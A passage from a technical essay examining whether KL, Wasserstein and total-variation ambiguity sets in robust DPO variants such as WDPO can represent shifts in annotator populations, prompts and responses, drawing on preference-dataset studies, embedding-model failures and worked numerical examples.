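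The shift in the running example lowers the share choosing A by 0.32 on the 30% of pairs that are contested, so it reverses $0.32 \times 0.3 = 9.6\%$ of all labels and changes no text. Its transport cost is $0.096k$. This is the lowest possible if every reversal has a cost of at least $k$, because the overall share of labels for A falls by 9.6 percentage points, which requires reversing at least 9.6% of labels.

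This distance is measured from the training population. If the ball is instead centred on the dataset and the deployment prompts are new, the radius must also cover the distance from the dataset's prompts to the new ones.

WDPO's practical algorithm uses the order-2 Wasserstein distance, which squares each cost before averaging and takes the square root of the result. The same shift is then at a distance of $k\sqrt{0.096} = 0.31k$. In both versions, the smallest ball that contains the shift lets the adversary reverse 9.6% of the labels.

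### Which labels the adversary reverses

The adversary doesn't have to reverse the labels that the real shift reverses. Reversing the label on a record with margin $M$ changes the sign of the margin, so the DPO loss rises by

$$\log(1+e^{M}) - \log(1+e^{-M}) = M.$$

The equality is exact because $\log(1+e^{M}) = M + \log(1+e^{-M})$. Every reversal uses the same amount of the ball's radius, so an adversary that may change only labels reverses those with the largest margins first. It never reverses a label with a negative margin, because this would reduce the loss.

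The policy that ordinary DPO learns in the running example has a margin of $\ln 19 = 2.94$ in favor of A on uncontested pairs and $\ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52$ on contested ones. The adversary therefore spends its whole budget on uncontested pairs:

| | Training | Real shift | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A on contested pairs | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Share choosing A on uncontested pairs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
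| Average loss | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Both shifts reverse 9.6% of the labels and lie at the same distance from the training distribution. The real shift adds $0.096 \times 1.52 = 0.15$ to the average loss, while the adversary's adds $0.096 \times 2.94 = 0.28$. The ball contains the real shift, but its worst-case distribution describes people who disagree about answers that nearly all real people agree on.

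Enlarging the ball doesn't help until it is very large. Uncontested records labeled A make up 66.5% of the data, and the adversary would reverse all of them before reversing any on a contested pair. Reversing them all takes a radius of $0.665k$, about seven times the radius needed to include the real shift. Jian and Yang avoid the problem by limiting reversals on each pair separately.

Reversing the labels of the pairs with the largest margins is realistic for sabotage. The simulated attacker in one of Jian and Yang's tests does this to training labels, using a reward model's margins. A changed population is more likely to reverse labels on pairs with small margins. People tend to disagree with earlier annotators on questions that already divided those annotators, and a policy fitted to the earlier labels has small margins on such questions.

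If text can change too, the adversary compares what each kind of change earns per unit of budget. A reversal earns $M/k$. In logistic regression with weights $\beta$ on the input, changing the input earns at most $\|\beta\|_*$, the steepest slope of the margin. (The star marks the norm that corresponds to the chosen distance between inputs.) Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $r$ in this case:

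$$\lambda r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\; M_i - \lambda k).$$

Here $\ell_i$ and $M_i$ are the loss and margin on record $i$, and $\lambda$ is the value of one more unit of budget, which is at least $\|\beta\|_*$. The adversary reverses only labels whose margins are at least $\lambda k$. If $k\|\beta\|_*$ exceeds every margin, the last term disappears and the method becomes ordinary regularized logistic regression with penalty $r\|\beta\|_*$. So a large but finite $k$ can give the same worst-case loss as an infinite $k$, even though the ball still contains distributions with reversed labels.

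### WDPO's gradient penalty

WDPO doesn't search for the worst distribution directly. Xu and colleagues replace the search with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the record, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the record changes. To see where this comes from, suppose each record $z_i$ is a point in a continuous space and moves by a small vector $\delta_i$. Its loss changes by about $\nabla_z \ell_i \cdot \delta_i$. An order-2 ball of radius $r$ limits the root-mean-square length of these moves to $r$, and the adversary does best by moving each record along its gradient, further where the gradient is larger. This gives

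$$\max_{W_2(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + r\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell_i\|_2^2}.$$

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved that for a smooth loss on a continuous space, this approximation becomes exact as the radius shrinks to zero. When the gradient doesn't change too quickly, the error is at most proportional to $r^2$. Xu and colleagues cite a later version of the theorem, in which the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the error is of order $1/n$.

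That radius suits sampling error but not a change in who uses the model. In the running example, the radius must be at least $0.31k$ whether the developer has a thousand records or a million, so for a large dataset the theorem doesn't cover a ball that contains the shift. Xu and colleagues report penalty weights of 0.005 and 0.01 for their Llama models. These equal $1/\sqrt{n}$ for 40,000 and 10,000 records, but that means little because the theorem leaves the constant open and the units depend on the embedding.

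The implementation departs from the formula in two ways. First, text consists of discrete tokens stored as integers, and a loss has no gradient with respect to an integer. According to their appendix, Xu and colleagues instead differentiate with respect to the output of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. The appendix doesn't separate the prompt from the responses, so the penalty presumably covers both. The label isn't among these vectors. It only determines which response the loss treats as preferred, and the penalty never changes this.

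Second, the algorithm drops the square root and adds $\rho_0\|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2$ to each record's loss, where $\rho_0$ is the penalty weight. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that $\sqrt{x} < x$ when $x > 1$, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the old one if the mean squared gradient exceeds 1. Below 1, the new penalty is smaller than the theory requires. Dropping the square root also removes the fixed radius. The squared penalty is the most an adversary could gain by moving a record if $1/(4\rho_0)$ times the squared distance were subtracted from the increase in loss. Such an adversary would move each record by $2\rho_0$ times its gradient, so the implied radius is $2\rho_0$ times the root-mean-square gradient. This radius changes during training, much as KLDPO's does at a fixed temperature.

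The penalty can't stand in for reversed labels. Take a pair on which a share $p$ of the annotators chose A, and let $m$ be the policy's margin in favor of A and $q = \sigma(m)$ the corresponding probability. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-q)\nabla_z m$ if the label is A and $q\nabla_z m$ if it is B, so the average squared gradient on the pair is

$$\big[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\big]\;\|\nabla_z m\|^2.$$

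The bracket is smallest at $q = p$, which is also the best probability under ordinary DPO. On contested pairs in the running example, this corresponds to a margin of 1.52, whereas the best margin for the deployment population is 0. If the dataset has a single label for a pair, the bracket keeps shrinking as the margin grows. The penalty can reduce overconfidence only through the other factor, the sensitivity of the margin to changes in the text. This may well happen in practice, because a network with large margins often has margins that change sharply with the text, but the size of the effect depends on the network and is unrelated to how many people might change their minds.

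The gradient penalty also can't represent a shift to a distant topic. The gradient describes the loss very close to each training record, and the loss can be almost flat there even if the network ranks responses badly on another topic. Most points near a token's vector don't correspond to any token. In a response, a language model reads each token as context for the next ones and also receives a score for predicting it. Changing the token's vector affects only the context, while the score still refers to the original token, so the penalty doesn't fully represent even the replacement of one word in a response.

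The penalty should encourage stability under small changes in wording, and Jian and Yang's experiments on emotional text offer some support. They replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and measured how often the policy ranked the preferred response higher. DPO's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.2% with a 0.5B-parameter Qwen model and from 88.8% to 87.8% with a 1B Llama model. WDPO's accuracy didn't fall with either model, though it started lower than DPO's, by about two points on Qwen and one point on Llama. When they changed the preferences instead, WDPO lost less accuracy than DPO on Qwen (0.9 points against 3.9) but slightly more on Llama (2.3 against 1.8). The Qwen result suggests that a smoother policy can sometimes help with changed preferences too, but the penalty didn't help reliably.

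### Does closeness in embedding space match human judgment?

The ground cost determines which records count as similar. For text, developers usually use embeddings, vectors that a network computes from words or sentences. This works for preference data only if people judge nearby texts similarly. When the adversary moves a response a short distance and keeps its label, the policy learns to rank the altered response as it ranked the original.

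Embedding models clearly fail to capture negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed the two equally close. Cosine similarity to the headline, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase.

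Cao then used a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. The models placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner for 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and for 23% of pairs rated above 0.8. With such a ground cost, turning "you should stop taking this medicine" into "you should not stop taking this medicine" could count as a smaller change than a harmless rewording.

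Embedding models also distinguish numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, one question asked who owned over 15%, and the answers gave stakes of 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied with the number format, and the best model reached 74% on numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8.

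*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) provides the nearest evidence for a changed dosage. It tested 24 models on lengths, masses, volumes and times. Two widely used models rated 2.5 kilograms as more similar to 7.5 kilograms than to 3 kilograms, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike in writing. Each model was scored on how well its ordering of distances matched the physical ordering, from 0 for no agreement to 100 for perfect agreement. The best model scored 50 and the average was 36. A tripled dose could therefore be closer to the original than a slightly increased dose would be. The models also often failed to recognize the same quantity in digits and in words, so an embedding distance can be too large for harmless changes as well as too small for dangerous ones.

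Some of this may be fixable. Cao substantially improved how an embedding model handles negation by giving more weight to the dimensions that distinguish a negation from a paraphrase, without retraining the model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes the embedding model on examples written by a language model. Opitz and Michail had less success with quantities. They trained a linear model to predict physical distance from the differences between embeddings, but this raised the average score by only three points, and no model scored above 52.

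These experiments compared single vectors for whole sentences, whereas WDPO uses one vector per token, so the results apply to it only loosely. But token vectors have a similar weakness. If the distance is Euclidean over the whole text, replacing ten words with synonyms moves the text about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as far as one replacement of similar size. A single substitution that turns "safe" into "unsafe" or 2 mg into 7 mg can therefore move the text less than a faithful paraphrase does.

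## Can a ball represent a changed annotator population?

A model's users can differ from its annotators in three ways. The same groups may be present in different proportions, the data may include a group that nobody has identified, or a group of users may be missing from the data. A KL ball can contain new proportions at a moderate radius and an unidentified group's preferences at a larger one. It can contain a missing group's preferences only if the annotators sometimes made the same choices. A Wasserstein ball can in principle contain all three changes if the distance between opposite labels is finite. The radius either ball needs depends on how much real groups disagree.

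### How much do real groups disagree?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' labels in MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first response significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better.

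These disagreements are between individuals, and some would occur even without groups. If four people labeled each pair in the running example, at least one would dissent on 55% of the contested pairs and 19% of the others, or 29% of all pairs. The example's overall level of disagreement is therefore realistic. But the two groups would have identical preferences on 44% of the pairs with a dissenter, so a developer can't treat the share of diverging pairs as the share of pairs that divide the groups.

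Several studies compare groups directly. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about topics of their choice and rate the responses. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a 7B Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

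Rankings don't show how strongly groups disagree about a specific pair. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided votes on the public leaderboard LMArena by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups favored different models 42% to 47% of the time. This measure compares only majorities, so the groups could differ as little as 51% and 49% support for the same model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes this problem in US opinion surveys, where two groups with opposite majority answers often have similar distributions of answers.

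Most demographic differences seem to be milder than those in the running example. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Black participants rated responses as 58% more sensitive than White participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. If these percentages are changes in odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, then when half of the comparison group reaches a given rating level, 61% of Black participants or 37% of people aged 51 to 60 would reach it. The gap in the running example, between 90% and 10%, is much wider.

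*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found even less difference between demographic groups. Ten annotators, mostly from the United States and Britain, judged each scenario, and all groups chose actions expressing a given trait about equally often. These rates are averages over many scenarios, so groups could still have made opposite choices on individual ones.

Disagreement clusters only partly by topic. Zhang and colleagues coded a sample of diverging pairs by hand and found that differences in length contributed to 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common causes, and all three can occur on any topic. Disagreements about values probably cluster more by topic. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analyzed eight safety datasets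 and estimated that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters would probably label them safe unless the rater pool included the right cultures.

To convert the rates of diverging pairs into distances, we assume that every diverging pair divides the two groups and that the minority's share rises from 10% to 50%, as in the running example. The table compares strongly divided groups, where one chooses A 90% of the time and the other 10%, with mildly divided groups, where the rates are 60% and 40%.

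| Pairs counted as contested | Share of pairs | KL in nats, strong division | Labels reversed | KL in nats, mild division | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, all diverging | 39% | 0.103 | 12.5% | 0.005 | 3.1% |
| HelpSteer2, all diverging | 24% | 0.063 | 7.7% | 0.003 | 1.9% |
| HelpSteer2, significant on both sides | 15% | 0.040 | 4.8% | 0.002 | 1.2% |
| MultiPref, significant on both sides | 11% | 0.029 | 3.5% | 0.001 | 0.9% |

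The strength of the division between annotators matters more than the share of contested pairs, especially for the KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of the change in a pair's label share. Unfortunately, published studies measure the strength of the division least often.

### Known groups in new proportions

When only the proportions of two groups change, the share of labels reversed is the change in the minority's share, times the difference in how often the groups choose B on contested pairs, times the share of pairs that are contested. In the running example this is $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 9.6\%$. The Wasserstein distance depends only on this product and the distance assigned to reversing a label, so it is the same whether the minority grows from 10% to 50% or from 1% to 41%. The KL divergence is larger in the second case (0.10 nats instead of 0.08) because labels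 for B are rarer at the start.

Both figures assume a ball around the population. A KL ball around the dataset also requires records of the minority's choices. If one annotator labels each contested pair, 82% of those pairs have no label for B. This falls to 45% with four annotators per pair and 14% with ten. For pairs without that label, reweighting has to rely on minority choices recorded for similar prompts.

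Whether such prompts exist depends on how the developer collected the data. In PRISM, only the person who wrote a prompt rated the responses to it. But Kirk and colleagues grouped similar prompts and found that in 84% of these groups, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. A KL ball can shift weight between their records to represent a more or less religious population.

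Reweighting wouldn't work if each group judged its own separate items. According to Saakyan and colleagues, CulturalFrames, a dataset of ratings of generated images, has this design. Giving more weight to one culture's records would also change which items appear, and the data can't show how that culture would judge the rest. Datasets with many judgments per item avoid the problem. The Community Alignment dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* has at least ten annotators on 2,582 of its prompts. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides many safety ratings of each conversation, along with the raters' demographics. One version has about 52 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in the United States and India.

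Changing the proportions of annotator groups also changes what people ask. In PRISM, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. A KL ball can contain the changes in prompts and preferences together, since reweighting a group's records changes both. In a Wasserstein ball, both changes count toward the same radius, so new prompts that are far from the old ones leave less room for a change in preferences.

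### A group that nobody has identified

Neither ball uses group labels, so a ball can cover a group that nobody knows exists. But the radius is hard to choose, because the developer can't compare the old and new proportions of an unknown group. This problem is common even in datasets that record demographics. Saakyan and colleagues found that accounting for age, gender and ethnicity removed an average of 5.25% of the variation between raters. Cultural zone, considered separately, explained 5.08%. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between people that these categories don't capture.

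Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a way to protect such groups using only a lower limit on their size. They measure distance with the chi-squared divergence, which, like KL, depends on the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_z P(z)\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)} - 1\right)^2.$$

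Suppose a group with distribution $P_g$ makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. Then $P(z)$ is at least $\alpha P_g(z)$ for every record, so the ratio $P_g(z)/P(z)$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is at most one half, the squared difference from 1 never exceeds $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, and neither does its average. A ball of radius

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}} - 1\right)^2$$

therefore contains every group whose share is between $\alpha_{\min}$ and one half. The worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the loss of any such group, so reducing it limits how badly the model can serve them.

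A slightly different argument gives a much smaller radius. The divergence equals the average squared ratio minus 1. Since the ratio averages 1 under $P$ and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, its average square is at most $1/\alpha$, so a radius of $1/\alpha_{\min} - 1$ is enough. This radius also works for groups larger than half the population, where the published formula can give too small a radius. For a minimum share of 10%, the radius falls from 81 to 9. The corresponding KL radius is $\ln(1/\alpha_{\min})$, which is 2.30 nats for the same share.

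But even the smaller ball, like a KL ball, also contains every other subset of that size. In the running example, the minority supplies 10% of the records. The 10% with the highest loss under the ordinary DPO policy are instead all the labels for B, on both kinds of pair, plus a few labels for A. Minority members supplied only 31% of these records. The average loss is 2.00 on this set and 0.61 on the minority's own records, so the robust objective overstates how badly the policy serves the minority. At the published radius of 81, the adversary can put all the weight on as little as 1.2% of the records. It would choose these from the labels for B on uncontested pairs, and the majority supplied 90% of those labels.

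Hashimoto and colleagues say that the bound is tight when losses are similar within each group and differ between groups, and loose when a group with a low average loss has a few very high losses. Preference data often resemble the loose case. People in different groups agree on most pairs, and every group includes some unusual choices and mistakes, which can have higher losses than a real minority preference.

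The method can still help when a group's losses are consistently high. Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers. They used the feedback to simulate how the user base would change as dissatisfied people left. With robust training, median satisfaction among minority users was 4.0 out of 5 instead of 3.7, and the share who would keep using the system was 0.85 instead of 0.70. Satisfaction in the other group fell only slightly. Dialect affects a large part of what someone types, so this is a more favorable case than a preference dataset with a few contested pairs.

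### A group missing from the data

A dataset with contributors from many countries can still have few or none from others. According to *PLURAL* (2026), PRISM includes nine respondents each from India and Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

Whether a KL ball can contain a missing group's preferences depends on how often the original annotators dissented. Suppose that only the majority in the running example labeled the data and that a new group, which chooses A on contested pairs 10% of the time, makes up half of the users. The required KL radius then depends on how unanimous the majority was:

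| Share of original annotators choosing A on contested pairs | KL divergence in nats | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 12.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 13.4% |
| 1.00 | Infinite | 13.5% |

In the first row, a moderate KL ball contains the new group's preferences although nobody from that group took part. The original annotators' labels for B can represent those preferences, even if those annotators chose B for different reasons. If the original data has no labels for B, reweighting cannot create them. The Wasserstein distance barely changes from row to row because it depends on how many labels differ, not on how rare the new labels were in the original data.

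Reversing labels can't help if the responses a group wants aren't in the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model only generates secular replies, no annotator can express a preference for the other kind. In the paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries, the English responses of 21 language models matched the value preferences of only 41% of participants. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled from a model contained at least one expressing traditional values.

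An experiment in the same paper separates the effect of missing labels from that of missing responses. An AI judge relabeled the PRISM comparisons, always choosing the response closer to a given value, such as traditional values. Training on these labels should have moved a model toward that value, but models trained with DPO and two other methods beat the original only slightly more often than chance. When a model instead wrote four deliberately different responses to each prompt, the win rates rose to about 70% to 90%. The judge had already supplied the labels that a traditional group might give, so an adversary that reverses labels would not have solved the problem. A Wasserstein ball can also contain new responses, but its definition does not direct the adversary toward the ones that a missing group would want.

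### AI judges as annotators

Many developers now get preference labels from language models or reward models instead of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that an AI system does. If people then use the model, the data contains no labels from the deployment population.

How well AI judges match people depends on the task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked a judge and six people whether responses violated a rubric. The judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found a larger gap for preferences about software design. GPT-5.4 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 with the majority human vote and GPT-5.5 had 0.59, while pairs of human experts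 averaged 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They replaced one person in a panel with a judge and checked whether the panel's disagreement rose by more than a set margin, 10% by default. The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs, or 95 with the best prompt for each judge.

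But a judge can agree well with people and still remove all dissent from the data. On contested pairs in the running example, two random annotators agree 70% of the time. A judge that always chooses A agrees with a random annotator 82% of the time, so it looks more reliable than a person, even though its dataset has no labels for B on these pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed 56% of the time about which argument was more persuasive, while an AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time. A similar effect may explain part of this result. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group, and they suggest testing each group separately when the groups are known.

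Agreement rates therefore don't determine how far AI labels are from human ones. Take the 86.7% and 88.9% from *EUDAIMONIA*, and suppose for simplicity that people are equally divided on every item. Two people agree 88.9% of the time if 94.1% of people give the usual answer. Two very different judges would match the other figure:

- A judge that gives the usual answer at random 91.6% of the time on every item. Moving from its labels to human ones reverses 2.5% of labels and has a KL divergence of 0.004 nats.
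- A judge that always gives the same answer to an item, which is the usual answer on 91.6% of items and the unusual one on the rest. Moving to human labels reverses 13.3% of them, and the KL divergence is infinite.

A developer can tell these apart by asking the judge about each item several times. Recording the judge's probability instead of a single choice would keep both labels in the support, but that probability may not reflect how people are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were about as decisive on pairs where annotators' preferences diverged as on pairs where they agreed. One public reward model gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.84 where annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.76 where most of them called the pair a tie.

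AI judges may still be useful for finding contested pairs. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people agreed more when AI ratings of the two responses were far apart. Saakyan and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models could identify items on which cultures disagree, but couldn't reliably predict how each culture would rate them. A developer could use a judge for most pairs and pay people from several groups to label the doubtful ones, which would add real disagreement to the dataset.

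### Opposite preferences and a single policy

Including both groups in the ambiguity set doesn't make it possible to satisfy both. On a contested pair in the running example, a policy that can't tell who is asking has one margin $m$ in favor of A for everyone. Since the two groups' choices mirror each other, the average of their expected losses is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{m}) \;\ge\; \ln 2 \approx 0.69,$$

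with equality only at $m = 0$. At least one group must therefore have a loss of 0.69 or more, although a separate policy for each would give both a loss of 0.33. The ambiguity set can only affect how the policy divides the loss between them. Ordinary DPO in the running example gives the majority a loss of 0.35 on contested pairs and the minority a loss of 1.56, and the fairest robust policy would give both 0.69. Using group labels during training, as Group Robust Preference Optimization does, doesn't change this if the deployed policy can't see the group.

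*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves a related impossibility result for methods that fit a single reward to diverse preferences, and illustrates how such a reward can follow the majority and ignore the minority. Kirk and colleagues found a similar conflict when they simulated a group choosing one model for everyone. Compared with a representative sample of 100 Americans, a sample of 100 White Americans chose models that the whole population liked slightly more on average but that non-White participants liked less. No model was the first choice more than 45% of the time in the US sample.

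Choosing at random between several models can help if they have different strengths. On LMArena, Khalaf and colleagues found that always using Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the pooled votes, but a mixture of four models maximized the win rate in the worst-off language group. The mixture improved results for the worst-off groups and modestly worsened them for the best-off ones. But the guaranteed win rate of such a mixture can't exceed 50%, and when groups have exactly opposite preferences over a single pair of responses, randomizing gives each group its preferred response only half the time.

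A policy can do better if the prompt reveals what the user wants, for instance through its language or a stated belief, because it can then answer the two groups differently. A third response might also satisfy both groups. In the survey from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, participants could choose a response that balanced opposing values, and their average scores clustered near the balanced position. But some may have reached that average by choosing opposite extremes on different prompts, so it is unclear how often a compromise would satisfy people on both sides.

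## Can a ball represent new prompts and new responses?

Users ask about things the training prompts didn't cover, and a tuned model writes responses that annotators never compared. A ball can represent some of these changes easily and others not at all, depending mainly on whether the dataset already contains something similar.

### A new mix of familiar topics

Suppose 10% of the training prompts are about coding, but 40% of the users' prompts are. If the prompts within each topic stay the same, the KL divergence depends only on these shares:

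$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} = 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

Reweighting can reproduce this shift by multiplying the weight of coding records by 4 and the weight of all other records by 2/3. A loss estimate from the reweighted data is then about as precise as one from an equally weighted dataset half the size. But a ball of radius 0.31 also lets the adversary delete any 27% of the records. The adversary will add weight to coding records only if the current policy has high losses on them.

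Nearly every future prompt will differ in wording from the old ones, so it matters whether old prompts can substitute for new ones. A new question about sorting a list probably has many close matches in the data, but the first question in Swahili has none if the dataset is entirely in English. Having even a few records on a topic makes a large formal difference. Raising a topic from 0.1% to 5% of prompts gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, whereas introducing one that is absent from the data gives an infinite divergence. In a dataset of 40,000 records, though, 0.1% is only 40 records, which would have to represent the whole topic.

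### How much do prompts change in use?

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They split the first prompts of 479,000 English conversations by time, location and type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote). They compared the splits using MAUVE, a similarity score computed from clusters of text embeddings. The score is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones, and random splits scored 0.96.

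They also fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one split and tested them on another. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test prompts, and judged which were better.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
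| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score predicted harm poorly in this experiment. Prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, but a mismatch in user type did far more harm than a mismatch in period. The experiment's design may explain part of this difference. In the comparison over time, the matched model also trained on all the earlier months, so the two training sets overlapped heavily. In the comparison between user types, the matched model may have seen near-copies of the test prompts, since frequent users often send the same template with small changes. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so its loss rates don't carry over directly to preference training.

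Seegmiller and Preum compared 90 pairs of prompts by hand to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. One was a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and one from Paris was in French, even though the language filter should have removed it. So real prompt shift seems to include new tasks and languages as well as changes in the proportions of existing kinds of prompts. A developer can't use MAUVE to choose a KL radius, because MAUVE summarizes a whole curve of divergences between mixtures of the two collections.

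### New topics and new wordings in a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball can contain prompts that are missing from the dataset, but its radius limits both how many prompts change and how far they move. Suppose a paraphrase is 0.05 away from the original prompt and prompts on different topics are 1 apart. Counting only the change in prompts, three shifts then have these distances from the training distribution:

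| Shift | KL, in nats | Total variation | Wasserstein | Wasserstein, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rises from 10% to 40% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| A new topic makes up 5% of prompts | Infinite | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Every prompt has a new wording | Infinite | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

(Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of records.)

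An ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 therefore contains both the shift that rewords every prompt and the shift that moves 5% of prompts to a new topic. The adversary uses whichever change raises the loss more per unit of distance. The order-2 version that WDPO uses squares the distances, which gives long moves much more weight relative to short ones, so a radius of 0.05 would let only 0.25% of prompts move to a new topic. A radius of 0.22 would allow 5%, but it would also let the adversary move every prompt more than four times as far as a paraphrase. WDPO's gradient penalty can't represent a distant topic at all.

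A realistic record on a new topic needs new responses too. If the adversary changes a request for a poem into a coding question but keeps two poems as the responses, no user will encounter the resulting record. If each response also moves a distance of 1, the Wasserstein distance for the new topic triples from 0.05 to 0.15. The adversary can also choose which new response counts as preferred, because the ground cost depends on the old label and not on what people would choose on the new topic.

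A small change in a prompt can reverse a preference. Each instance in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, has four responses in different styles and a prompt to suit each one. In one instance, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. An embedding could easily place these two prompts close together. An adversary that moves one prompt to the other and keeps the label would then teach the policy to prefer the wrong style. The benchmark also contains two paraphrases of each prompt, which should leave the preference unchanged. A good ground cost would have to place paraphrases close together and prompts for different audiences far apart, even when they all share a topic.

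### Total variation balls

The total variation distance can also be written as half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P) = \tfrac12\sum_z |Q(z)-P(z)|.$$

Total variation distance equals the Wasserstein distance with a ground cost of 1 for any change to a record, however small. A total variation ball of radius $\rho$ therefore lets the adversary replace a share $\rho$ of the records with anything, including prompts on topics missing from the dataset.

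In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović use this ball to protect against new prompts. They apply it to reward models, DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that tunes a policy to increase its reward. For reward models and DPO, the ball covers whole records, so responses and labels can change along with the prompts. For PPO, it covers only the prompts, and the current policy generates the responses.

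The worst case in this ball has a simple form. The adversary removes the share $\rho$ of records with the lowest losses and puts that probability on the record with the highest loss:

$$\max_{\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = (1-\rho)\,\bar\ell_{1-\rho} + \rho\,\ell_{\max},$$

where $\bar\ell_{1-\rho}$ is the average loss on the remaining records. If the ball includes unseen records, $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest loss on any possible record, which nobody can compute for a language model and which may be enormous.

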